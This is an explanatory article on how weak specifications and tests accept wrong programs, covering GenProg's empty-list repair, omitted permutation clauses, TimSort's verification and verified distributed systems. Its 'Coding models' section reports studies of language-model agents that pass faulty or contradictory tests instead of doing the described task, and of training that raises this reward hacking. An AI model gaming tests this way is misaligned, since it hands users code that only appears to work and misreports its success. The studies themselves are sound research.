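Violating one clause at a time also missed checks that fail only on outputs with several faults. Nelson and colleagues therefore tried every combination of satisfied and violated clauses. They also added clauses that describe common errors, such as comparing lengths instead of contents. For sorting, a test pair could satisfy 22 of the resulting combinations. They generated ten pairs for each combination, once with Hypothesis, a Python library that generates random test data, and once with a solver that searches for pairs satisfying a logical formula.

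The table shows how many of the sorting checks failed each group of tests.

| Clause tested | 2020 tests | Solver | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Same size | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Same elements, ignoring repetition | 34 | 46 | 46 |
| Same elements, counting repetition | 34 | 72 | 76 |
| Any of these, or several at once | 50 | 77 | 83 |

The failure rate for sorting rises from 25% to 41% with the Hypothesis tests. The elements clause is still the main problem, and the increase from 46 to 76 suggests that many students had overlooked repetition, as the researchers had.

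For stable matching, the number of failures rose from 14 to 98 with the solver and 102 with Hypothesis. The 2020 tests included only one pair in which somebody was left out, and that pair could not detect a check that looked for missing candidates but not missing companies. For topological sorting, both tools found 96 failures. The follow-up counts 86 under the old tests, instead of 106. About half the checks for each of these two problems were therefore faulty, which removes the main support for the idea that students write better checks when they can't picture an implementation. Nelson and colleagues call student performance "a more mixed story" than before, but still consider property-based testing accessible to undergraduates.

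The course staff had also missed a case. Their own tests, refined over several years, did about as well as the automated ones for sorting, but for topological sorting they caught 135 faulty checks, while each tool caught 159. In the staff's tests, every output with a repeated item also contained an item that was not in the input. A check that tested for new items but not for repeated ones would therefore reject all of these outputs and appear complete.

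Even the automated tests nearly missed one faulty check for topological sorting. Its author had switched off the code that looked for repeated items and relied instead on a count of ordering constraints, which usually, but not always, detected them. The check passed the staff's tests, the 2020 tests and all the solver's tests, and failed only one test from Hypothesis. Nelson and colleagues then spent 15 minutes writing a clause for this error, after which the solver and Hypothesis both caught it reliably.

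All of these students attended one highly selective university. *Right or Wrong* (2024) studied novices writing properties in Alloy, a language for modelling software, and found that their properties also often allowed too much. The novices did best in relational logic, but even there only 37% of their properties were correct. Properties were often too permissive when they described behaviour over time or used quantifiers such as "for all", which the clauses of a sorting specification also use.

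### The same omission in published proofs

Experts left out the same clause in work meant to demonstrate rigorous programming. *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies* (Gerhart and Yelowitz, 1976) collects errors and points of confusion from published examples, many of them used to teach new methods. Gerhart (1976) counts 12 programs or classes of programs from 18 papers and theses in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, a report for NASA that reprints the paper. Four of the 12 concern specifications.

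Gerhart and Yelowitz cite work on sorting and searching by King, Deutsch, Mills, and McGowan and Kelly, and report that the examples often omit the permutation clause and require only that the output be ordered. They don't say which examples omit it. Without that clause, a loop that sets every element of the array to 0 counts as a sort, a point they credit to Ralph London and to Hoare.

Some authors omitted the permutation clause deliberately. It is awkward to state and prove with loop invariants, and many sorting programs change an array only by swapping two elements at a time, which cannot add or lose elements. An author could therefore prove the ordering formally and check the permutation clause by inspection. Gerhart and Yelowitz accept this, provided the author says explicitly that ordering is only part of the specification.

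Proofs that a sorting program is correct use three facts about permutations: every array is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is a permutation of the original. These facts are safe to use in a proof but too weak to serve as a definition, because all three remain true if "is a permutation of" is replaced with "has the same sum as". A specification that relied on them alone would allow [0, 0, 0, 7] as the output for [3, 1, 2, 1], since both lists add up to 7.

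The searching examples left out a different requirement, that the program leave the table unchanged. They required it to return a position where the table holds the key, or to establish that the key is absent, so a program could satisfy them by writing the key into the first position and returning 1.

Work by King, Wegbreit and Deutsch contained another faulty specification, for a program that tests whether a number A is prime. The program should set J to 0 if A is prime and to 1 if it is not. The formal version required that if J = 0, no number from 2 to A − 1 divides A, and that if J = 1, the variable I divides A. A program that sets J to 2 satisfies both conditions vacuously. A program that sets I to A and J to 1 also satisfies them, because every number divides itself, but it classifies every number as not prime.

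Gerhart had made a similar mistake in a 1972 dissertation, in a proof about a program that generates magic squares. The specification required the rows, columns and main diagonals to have the same sum, but not that the square contain each of the numbers from 1 to N², so a square of zeros satisfies it. Gerhart and Yelowitz write that the author became absorbed in a difficult proof and forgot the requirement. They also tell of a professor who set magic squares as an exercise with the same incomplete specification and was furious when a student submitted a program that fills the square with zeros.

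Gerhart and Yelowitz wrote to some of the authors about the remaining case, on linked data structures, but still could not establish whether the published assertions were wrong or they had misread them.

None of the four specification problems seemed to affect the published programs. Gerhart points out that testing is unlikely to reveal this kind of error, as a tester would compare the program's output with the same faulty specification. A proof has a better chance because it may show that the program does more than the specification requires. The prime-number proof contained a different clue, since it never used the assumption that A was at least 2.

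Gerhart and Yelowitz recommend the "absurd program test", in which one looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without starting from a solution already in mind. If that program obviously doesn't do the job, the specification is inadequate. A student using this test to check a sort would consider outputs that no sensible programmer's code would produce, including ones with elements that weren't in the input.

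## A repair program that returned an empty list

Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test relies on a person to imagine an absurd program. Automatic repair tools can produce one without that help, because they try many edits and keep whatever passes the tests. One of these tools, GenProg, edits faulty C programs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list.

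Returning an empty list was a success by GenProg's own standard. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) defines a repair as a change that makes a program pass a given set of tests, so the tests are the whole specification. Tests can be weak because they accept wrong outputs, as they did here, or because they cover too few inputs. A test that required [1, 1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 2, 1] would have rejected the empty list, but it would not constrain the output for any other input.

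### How GenProg searches

The user supplies the program, at least one test that it fails because of the bug, and several tests that it passes. The passing tests represent behaviour that the repair should preserve. With the settings that Le Goues and colleagues used in 2012, the search goes as follows:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It may change only statements that the failing test executes, and it rarely changes those that a passing test executes too.
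2. It makes 40 variants of the program through random mutations. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps it with another statement, with equal probability. The other statement can come from anywhere in the program, but GenProg never writes new code.
3. It compiles each variant and runs the tests. A variant earns 1 point for each originally passing test that it passes and 10 points for passing the originally failing test. If it doesn't compile, it scores 0.
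4. It selects variants, favouring high scores, then combines them in pairs and mutates them again. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a variant passes every test or ten generations have gone by.
5. It discards every change in the successful variant that makes no difference to the test results.

A deletion is much easier to find this way than most real repairs. Suppose a program has 500 statements and the failing test executes 50 of them, all equally likely to change. A single mutation makes one particular deletion with probability 1/3 × 1/50, or 1 in 150. To make one particular insertion, GenProg must also pick the right statement to copy, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/50 × 1/500, or 1 in 75,000. A real repair may need several insertions at once. It may also need code that appears nowhere in the program, and then GenProg can't find it.

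The passing tests are supposed to rule out destructive edits. Le Goues and colleagues describe a web server that an attacker can crash with a malformed request. A version that ignores every request no longer crashes, so it passes the test for the bug, but it fails a test that fetches a page. Lincoln Laboratory's tests did not rule out destructive edits.

### Where the story comes from

The best-known version appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which compiles 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. The paper cites a 2013 talk by Westley Weimer, one of its co-authors and a developer of GenProg.

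The slides for that talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer 2013), appear to be the earliest written source. Weimer gave the talk at a conference in St Petersburg that August. According to the single slide on the case, Lincoln Laboratory tested GenProg on "sort", the tests checked for sorted order, and GenProg's fix was to "always output the empty set". Weimer adds on the slide that more tests yield a better repair. According to the talk's abstract, reprinted in gp-bibliography, a catalogue of work on evolving programs, Weimer would discuss GenProg's mistakes only "time permitting".

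The incident is poorly documented. Both accounts seem to come from Weimer, although another organisation ran the evaluation. Neither includes the faulty program, the tests or the edit, so nobody can repeat the run. The output is an "empty set" in the 2013 account and an "empty list" in the 2018 one. The story is still credible, since a developer of the tool told it even though it reflects badly on the tool, and the search procedure makes such a result likely, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

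The slides also describe a case that is easier to check against published work. GenProg's first repair of a web server removed its ability to handle POST requests, which send data to the server, because the five passing tests only fetched pages. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. This fits the experiments Le Goues and colleagues published in 2012, in which the server had six passing tests covering both kinds of request. The patch fixed the bug by reusing safer code from elsewhere in the program.

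Comparing each output with the correct answer doesn't help if the program can change the answer. Lehman and colleagues describe another GenProg experiment in which one variant deleted the files that held the correct outputs. The scoring code then gave every variant a perfect score. The trivial solution to Hoare's division example similarly overwrote the numbers it was supposed to divide.

Weimer recommended asking, for any test, whether a program that is empty, loops forever, or always crashes could pass it. A later set of lecture slides, *Automated Program Repair*, attributes the problem to people writing tests on the assumption that the developers are "reasonable humans".

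### How many repairs were correct

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches, and patches from two related tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

Qi and colleagues first checked whether the patched programs gave the right output on the test inputs that GenProg had used to accept them. Only 110 of 414 GenProg patches did. They blame "weak proxies", acceptance tests that check some easier property instead of the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. For PHP, a programming language, the patched version also ran the script that judged it, and a crash could count as a pass. These two programs account for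 all 304 patches that failed the recheck.

Of the 414 patches, 110 passed the recheck by giving the right outputs on the test inputs, but only 5, covering 2 of the 105 defects, fixed the problem. Of the 110, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function.

Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that does nothing except remove functionality. It did at least as well as the others:

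| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a patch that gives the right test outputs | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 | 3 |

Deletions often passed the tests because only one test used the faulty feature. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress any non-empty file. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened an old security hole.

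In this study, "correct" means as the developers intended, which Qi and colleagues inferred from the developers' own versions of the programs. For every GenProg patch they rejected at this stage, they also supplied an input on which it fails, so the rejections are hard to dispute. The total of 105 defects is less reliable, because 36 of the supposed defects were deliberate changes to what the program did. Without those, GenProg would still have correctly fixed at most 2 of 69.

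The study also qualifies Weimer's remark that more tests yield a better repair. Qi and colleagues corrected the acceptance checks, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to exclude those patches, GenProg produced none. The stronger tests shrank the set of acceptable programs but did not help GenProg find one.

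Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. GenProg's edits may be unable to express most of the correct repairs, and its scores give the search little guidance. When the original program fails only one test, a variant that is halfway to a repair scores no better than the original. Weimer had expressed the quality of a repair as the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the tests. The tests limited the quality of the sorting program's repair, while the technique was the limit in the reruns.

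### Judging repairs with other tests

Reading hundreds of patches is slow and relies on the reader's judgement. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used a second set of tests instead. One of its co-authors was Claire Le Goues, first author on the 2012 GenProg paper.

Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the assignment and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. They let GenProg use one set to make a repair and judged the result with the other. A patch that passes the first set but fails some of the second is said to overfit, a term from machine learning for a result that fits its training data too closely.

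GenProg found a patch for 466 of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. The median patch passed all the tests that GenProg had used, but only 75% of the others. Patches overfitted less when GenProg used more of the instructor's tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, the repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

One of the programs was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It failed one of the six generated tests, and GenProg's patch made it pass them all. The second number was smaller than the first in only one of the six tests, and the median in that test was the third number. The patched program returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, so for 6, 2 and 8 it returns 8 instead of 6. It passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the original program did.

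The students' own fixes also overfitted, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between their fixes and the tools'. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not the tests themselves. So overfitting isn't limited to random search, though the students were beginners and the programs were very short. The second set of tests is also incomplete, so a patch that passes it may still be wrong.

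### The developers' later view

In a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues accept that tests are always partial, and that some program will always satisfy a partial specification without satisfying the full, unwritten one. They defend relying on tests because most existing software has no formal specification but often has tests, which let GenProg work on many kinds of programs and bugs. They note that tests remain the standard way to guide repair tools, including recent ones based on machine learning.

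The way researchers judge patches has changed. In 2012 the tool's developers discussed selected patches one by one, and tried some on recorded workloads and random inputs. Researchers now usually compare a patch by hand with the fix that the program's developers wrote, and often add tests that the tool has not seen. Le Goues and colleagues think this comparison is probably too strict, because any bug has many possible fixes.

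Their example is a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, that deleted a faulty loop, which limited the server to 127 kinds of request tag. The developers' own fix kept the loop. The server defines only about 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

They also argue that losing a feature can be acceptable when the bug is a severe security hole and nobody is available to fix it. To test a PHP patch that disabled one kind of text replacement, they replayed 12,000 recorded requests, and the share that gave a different result was not statistically significant. This is a fair defence of some deletions, but it depends on knowing how people use the program, and no user of a sorting program would accept an empty list.

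### Coding models

Unlike GenProg, a language model that writes code can read a description of the task as well as the tests. If the tests are weak, it can still do what the description asks.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models follow the tests instead of the task description. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the descriptions and told the models to give priority to the description. They then counted how often the models passed, since every pass meant that a model had departed from its instructions.

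The rates depended on both the task and the instructions. When one expected value was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks that involved bugs in real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short, self-contained problems. On short problems whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the software projects with contradictory tests, an option to hand the task to a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model.

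Zhong and colleagues measured what a model does when it cannot satisfy both the tests and the description. These figures don't measure how often models go wrong in ordinary work, where tests seldom contradict the task. The altered tests reject every correct program, whereas Lincoln Laboratory's tests accepted correct sorts as well as the empty list.

Some newer models still do this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave models programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents broke it after reading a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who did not see the sentence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. The added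 sentence was true and did not permit breaking the rule, so learning that the tests decide acceptance was apparently enough to change what many agents did.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that are correct but incomplete, using a design much like that of Smith and colleagues. Coding agents built 30 systems, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but the pass rate of those built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Large gaps were more common on larger systems and with weaker models, and further rounds of revision did not reliably close them.

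Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task. This is probably too broad, because an agent that tries to build a working database but makes mistakes will also do better on simple tests than on combined ones. Weaker models have larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the difference came from lack of skill. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on the program, since in both cases the visible tests overstate how well it works.

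Training is one cause of the deliberate cases. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where unintended actions could earn a high score. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models took such actions. Like GenProg's selection step, this training favours whatever scores well, and the same can happen when a verifier's proof replaces the tests. Letting models reason for longer also raised the rate, but by less. Countermeasures applied after training reduced the rate, but not to zero.

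## What proofs about library sorts and distributed systems leave out

Java's standard library sorts arrays of objects with TimSort, an algorithm that Python and Android also use. In 2015, a team that included de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove that Java's version sorts correctly. They had already verified two simpler sorting programs with KeY, a verifier for Java. The proof failed because a bug made the program crash on certain very long arrays. The team fixed the bug and proved that the new version doesn't crash, but they didn't prove that it sorts correctly.

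"Always stops and never crashes" is an even weaker specification than Alice's. A method can satisfy it by returning immediately without changing the array. Yet any serious attempt to prove that the library sort met it would have exposed this bug, which was in software that ran on billions of devices.

### How a false invariant crashed Java's sort

TimSort scans the array for stretches that are already in order, called runs. It keeps a stack of their lengths and merges neighbouring runs until only one is left. To keep the stack short, it is supposed to maintain the invariant that each run is longer than the one above it on the stack, and longer than the two above it put together. Run lengths then grow so quickly from the top of the stack downwards that even a huge array needs only a few dozen entries, and Java's developers reserved at most 40.

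After adding a run, the program checked the invariant only for the top three runs. Suppose the stack holds runs of lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks that 80 is more than 45 + 30 and that 45 is more than 30. Both are true, so it stops merging. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant is false one place further down, where the program doesn't check it.

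A single violation of the invariant does no harm, but after many, the runs on the stack are shorter than the developers had assumed, so more runs fit into the array and the stack can outgrow its 40 entries. The team constructed an array of 67,108,864 elements that needs 41 entries, and Java's sort crashed on it. Ordinary testing was very unlikely to produce such an array, although an attacker could build one. After an earlier bug report, the developers had raised the limit for medium-sized arrays from 19 entries to 24 without noticing that the invariant was false.

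The repair makes the program check the top four runs instead of three, with almost no effect on speed. The team then used KeY to prove that the repaired code maintains the invariant, stops and never crashes. This took more than two million proof steps, about 5,000 of them by hand. KeY ran out of memory on the two long methods that do the merging, so the proof covers 15 other methods but not the two most likely to lose an element. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* (Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the TimSort proof showed neither that the output is in order nor that it is a permutation of the input.

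Python's developers quickly adopted the repair, but Java's did not, so the proof doesn't apply to the version Java kept. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) later reported another bug in that version that can make the sort fail. The original bug had also spread to other languages. *TimSort algorithm is incorrect* (acehreli, 2015) reported it in the D language's standard library on the day de Gouw's blog post about it appeared.

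This weak specification, "never crashes", was useful because nobody had chosen the program to fit it. Java's developers had already written the program to sort, so its faults were likely to be honest mistakes, such as a miscalculated stack size, and many honest mistakes cause crashes. A correct sort never crashes, so the specification is sound relative to the user's intent, and any program that violates it is wrong no matter how much the specification leaves out.

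### Proofs that include order and permutation

Java sorts large arrays of numbers with a different algorithm, a version of quicksort. It picks two elements, called pivots, and divides the other elements into those below both, those between them and those above both. It then sorts each part the same way. Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues (2017), in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, used KeY to prove that the output is an ordered permutation of the input. Their specification also requires the method to stop, to throw no exception and to change nothing in memory except the array.

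Gerhart and Yelowitz accepted an informal check of the permutation clause for programs that only swap elements, but Java's quicksort also overwrites them. To save time, it keeps the pivots in separate variables and puts the first and last elements in their places. For example, the array [5, 2, 9, 7, 1] with pivots 2 and 7 temporarily becomes [5, 5, 9, 1, 1], which is not a permutation of the original. Beckert and colleagues therefore wrote a loop invariant about the array as it would be with the pivots stored at its two ends, here [2, 5, 9, 1, 7], which is a permutation. They also had to prove a new lemma about permutations before KeY could use this invariant.

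Proving order and termination took about two months, including breaking the code into pieces that KeY could handle. The permutation proof took roughly two more weeks, plus time spent on the lemma and on improving the methods. So the permutation clause, which published proofs had often omitted, did not take most of the time here, although its proof benefited from the earlier work.

Beckert and colleagues also found a false invariant in a comment on the single-pivot part of Java's quicksort. According to the comment, every element in the last part of the divided array is larger than the pivot, but one can be equal to it. This is harmless, because the program sorts that part later and the element ends up at its left edge. In a rough test, the program was faster with the false invariant than with a correction. An invariant in a comment is the programmer's explanation of how the code works, and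 users don't need it to be true as long as the array comes out sorted.

The proof covers quicksort, but Java uses other algorithms for short arrays, nearly sorted arrays and some number types. Michael Kirsten separately verified the algorithm for short arrays.

In 2024, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues verified a sorting program of about 900 lines that was 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as Java's own sort on large random arrays. The specification of the main method is eight lines long, but the proof in KeY required another 2,500 lines of annotations, and the project took about four person-months. They found that the original program never stopped on some arrays that contained a single value many times. A proof of order and permutation under partial correctness would not have caught this bug. They found it because they also had to prove that the program stops, although a trivial program easily satisfies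 that requirement.

This proof has limits too. It assumes that memory never runs out, which is reasonable for a program that needs little extra space, and it excludes arrays within a few hundred elements of Java's maximum length.

Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat (2026), in *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq*, verified a less common algorithm in two proof systems. Their version of patience sort builds an ordered list by adding each element to the front or back if it fits there, and sets the rest aside. It then sorts the rest the same way and merges the two lists. For Alice's input [3, 1, 2, 1], scanned from the left, it builds [1, 1, 3], sets aside [2], and merges the two lists into [1, 1, 2, 3].

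They list five ways in which earlier proofs defined a permutation: deleting matching elements, pairing up positions, counting occurrences, comparing filtered lists and comparing multisets. In Theorema, one of the two systems, they use multisets, which suit an algorithm that splits its input because the multisets of the two parts must add up to the multiset of the whole. In the example, {1, 1, 3} and {2} add up to {1, 1, 2, 3}, so no element has been lost or added. They write that proofs of the permutation clause are often more involved than proofs of order, and that the choice of definition makes a large difference.

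Drămnesc and colleagues present three versions of the algorithm, from a simple but very slow one to a more efficient one. All three sort correctly, and the proofs don't address their speed.

### Choosing how much to prove

Proving a program's full behaviour takes a lot of work, partly because someone has to find an invariant for every loop. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) explain in *Loop invariants* that methods looking only for specific errors can work on programs with little extra annotation.

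SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with its own verifier, lets programmers choose between these extremes. In *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, Dross, Foliard and colleagues describe five levels of assurance, each including those below it, and how Altran UK, an engineering company with long experience of SPARK, uses them. The last column of the table applies the levels to a sorting procedure that does nothing.

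| Level | What it establishes | Typical use at Altran UK | Does a sort that leaves the array unchanged pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows SPARK's rules | A step towards the other levels | Yes |
| Bronze | No use of uninitialised variables, correct data flow | Some of the least critical software | Yes |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as division by zero | The default for all software | Yes |
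| Gold | Chosen key properties | Software with an important safety or security property | It depends on the properties |
| Platinum | A complete specification of behaviour | Some of the most critical software | No |

A sort that does nothing would reach gold if the chosen property were the permutation clause, but not if it were the order clause. Dross and colleagues give a more typical example of a gold property, that a lift doesn't move while its doors are open. A lift that never moves also satisfies this property. That is acceptable because the property is meant to prevent one dangerous failure, and anyone who tests the lift will notice that it doesn't move.

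Altran has also tried combining a silver-level proof with tests of the full specification. SPARK's preconditions and postconditions can run as code, so the company generates random inputs and checks the outputs against the postconditions.

Higher levels take more work, but even the lowest can take considerable effort for old code. Engineers at Thales, a defence and electronics company, spent five person-days trying to bring a large air-defence program up to stone level and didn't finish, mainly because of its size. Pointers, which their version of SPARK did not allow, caused the most trouble. In other trials, Thales proved that code was free of run-time errors. One team had two days of training and 20 days of consulting, and another taught itself with online support.

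At SPARK's gold and platinum levels, programmers often write ghost code, which exists only to help the proof. The 2017 slide deck *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* lists uses for such code, including proving intermediate lemmas and supplying evidence that a property holds.

In *Quicksort Verified by SPARK*, Easterling, who was learning SPARK, set out to prove a quicksort to platinum level, with four properties: no run-time errors, termination, order and permutation. Termination needed one line of specification, because each recursive call leaves out the pivot and so works on a shorter array. The permutation clause took much more work.

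Easterling uses a permutation map to prove that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The map lists, for each position in the input, where that element ends up in the output. For the input [3, 1, 2, 1] and the output [1, 1, 2, 3], the map [4, 1, 3, 2] works if positions start at 1. The map must also contain every position exactly once. Without that condition, the map [3, 1, 2, 1] would be valid for the wrong output [1, 2, 3, 9], because both 1s in the input would map to the same 1 in the output and nothing would map to the 9.

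The map should have been ghost code, but SPARK did not yet let programmers pass it between procedures that way. The finished program therefore has to update the map while it sorts, which roughly doubles its work. It also accepts only whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 and arrays of up to 2,999 elements, although Easterling expects the same proof to work for other types. Easterling points out that a sceptic needs to read only the preconditions and postconditions, since the verifier checks the rest. This saves effort, but the sceptic still has to notice anything missing from those conditions.

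### Faults in verified distributed systems

For larger systems, even experts can miss something. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers: IronFleet, written mainly in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written mainly in the proof language Coq. They read the code and specifications, ran tests and found 16 faults:

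| Where the fault was | Number | Examples of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A missing guarantee |
| Verification tools | 3 | Accepting incorrect programs |
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Crashes, corrupted data |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in the protocols that coordinate the computers, but all the faults they found were elsewhere. Protocol faults are common in unverified systems, so the proofs had worked well for the part they covered.

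Most of the faults arose where verified code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings. For example, Chapar's designers assumed a reliable network, but its unverified code used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client set a value to "NA" and then changed it to "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the "NA" message again, and Chapar applied it a second time. A third client could see the reply, but the request had changed back to "NA". Chapar is supposed to prevent clients from seeing an effect without its cause.

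An assumption of this kind works like a precondition that unverified code can break, so a stronger postcondition would not have helped Chapar.

IronFleet makes several copies of a service behave like a single server, but its specification did not guarantee that the server would carry out each request exactly once. Its main example is a counter. If a client asks the counter to add 1 and the network delivers the message twice, the specification allows the counter to go up by 2. Fonseca and colleagues record no wrong results or crashes from this fault, but it meant that the proof did not establish a property users might reasonably expect.

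Some users don't need that guarantee. Repeating "set x to 5" is harmless if nothing else has changed x in the meantime, but repeating "add 1" is not. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT class notes on the paper, gives a similar guarantee as an example of something a specification may wrongly include or omit.

Fonseca and colleagues caution against generalising from 16 faults in three research prototypes. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. But the developers confirmed or fixed nearly all the faults they reported, and most were in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary of the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for this boundary that detect 13 of the 16 faults.

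### Checking existing code and generating new code

A proof that a program meets a weak specification can be strong evidence that the program is correct if it already existed, but almost no evidence if a tool generated it to satisfy that specification. Suppose 100 programmers each try to write a sorting program. Ninety of the programs are correct, 8 crash on some input, and 2 never crash but lose elements. A program picked at random has a 90% chance of being correct. Proving that it never crashes raises that chance to 90 out of 92, or about 98%. The specification still allows programs that do nothing, but none of the programmers wrote one.

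A tool that searches for the shortest program that provably never crashes will return one that does nothing. The proof is as valid as before, but it is no evidence that the program sorts, because the tool wasn't searching for a program that does. GenProg's empty list came about in much the same way, with tests in place of a proof. A proof is similarly weak evidence if the programmer may be acting in bad faith, since they can also look for whatever the specification allows.

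Code can move from one situation to the other without any change to its specification. If someone asked a tool for a simpler version of IronFleet's counter and accepted any program proved to meet the same specification, the tool could leave out whatever prevents repeated requests from counting twice. Before using the specification this way, its authors would need to find the gap, either by reading the specification closely or by using a tool that searches for weak specifications.

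## A specification experts rated strong that accepts the empty list

Reading a specification closely doesn't always reveal that it is weak. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write specifications and programs for 178 simple programming tasks. With their best prompt, Dafny verified GPT-4's program for 114 of the tasks. Because Dafny will also verify a program against a weak specification, Misu and colleagues reviewed the specifications for these tasks by hand, and rated 103 of them strong. The team had experience with this kind of work, since two of them had just spent about 220 hours writing 50 verified programs to use as examples.

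One of the 103 tasks was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote two postconditions, which require that every element of the result is in both arrays and that no element occurs twice in the result. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the user wants 4 and 5. The specification allows [4, 5] and [5, 4], but it also allows [4], [5] and []. The empty list satisfies both postconditions vacuously because it has no elements.

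Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first clause (`==>` to `<==>` in Dafny) repairs the specification. Every common element must then appear in the result, so only [4, 5] and [5, 4] remain.

Wrenn and colleagues' students more often forgot to forbid invented elements than missing ones. GPT-4's specification has the opposite gap, since it allows missing elements. The reviewers may have overlooked this because people often say "if" when they mean "if and only if", though nobody seems to have asked the reviewers. Looking at the program wouldn't have exposed the gap either, because the program did return all the common elements.

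Researchers have since built tools that look for such gaps. Each tool changes the expected output, the program or the specification itself, then checks whether the output or program still satisfies the specification.

### Changing the expected output

Lahiri found the gap in the common-elements specification by testing the specification without its program. Each task came with three tests, which pair an input with an expected output. Lahiri's tool first checks that the specification accepts all the expected outputs. It then alters each expected output in up to five ways and calculates

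completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

The common-elements specification scored 0.6 because it accepted [4] and [5]. Under the rules Lahiri gives, the tool alters an array by dropping one element or inserting a random value. All three expected outputs for this task had two elements, so these rules would never produce the empty list. The tool still detected the gap because a specification that lets a program omit every element also lets it omit one.

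A computer can check some specifications by running the formula on the altered output, but others contain conditions it can't run, such as a "for all" over infinitely many values. Lahiri therefore evaluates specifications symbolically. The tool replaces the program's body with a few lines that fix the input and assign the altered output to `result`, and Dafny then tries to prove the postconditions for those values.

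Dafny can fail to find a proof that exists, so Lahiri scores a specification only if Dafny can prove that it accepts the correct outputs. The proof for an altered output would be almost identical, so if Dafny can't prove that the specification accepts the altered output, the specification probably rejects it, though Lahiri presents this as a conjecture.

The tool could check only 64 of 153 specifications. Many of the others failed because the tool could not yet read the Dafny files properly, but some were hard to prove even for one concrete value. To prove that 97 is prime, for example, the prover has to check every smaller number that might divide it.

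With a few exceptions, specifications that the reviewers rated strong scored above 0.66 and those they rated weak scored below it. Two of the exceptions were further mistakes by the reviewers. One task was to find the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but the specification required only that the result be no smaller than any difference, so 1,000 would be acceptable for [3, 1, 2]. The other task was to remove from one array everything that occurs in a second. Its specification had the same "if" as the common-elements specification, so it also accepted the empty list.

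The check on correct outputs also revealed a different kind of mistake. One specification for cubing a number failed because Misu and colleagues had miscopied a test so that it gave the cube of 5 as 25.

### Choosing which mistakes to try

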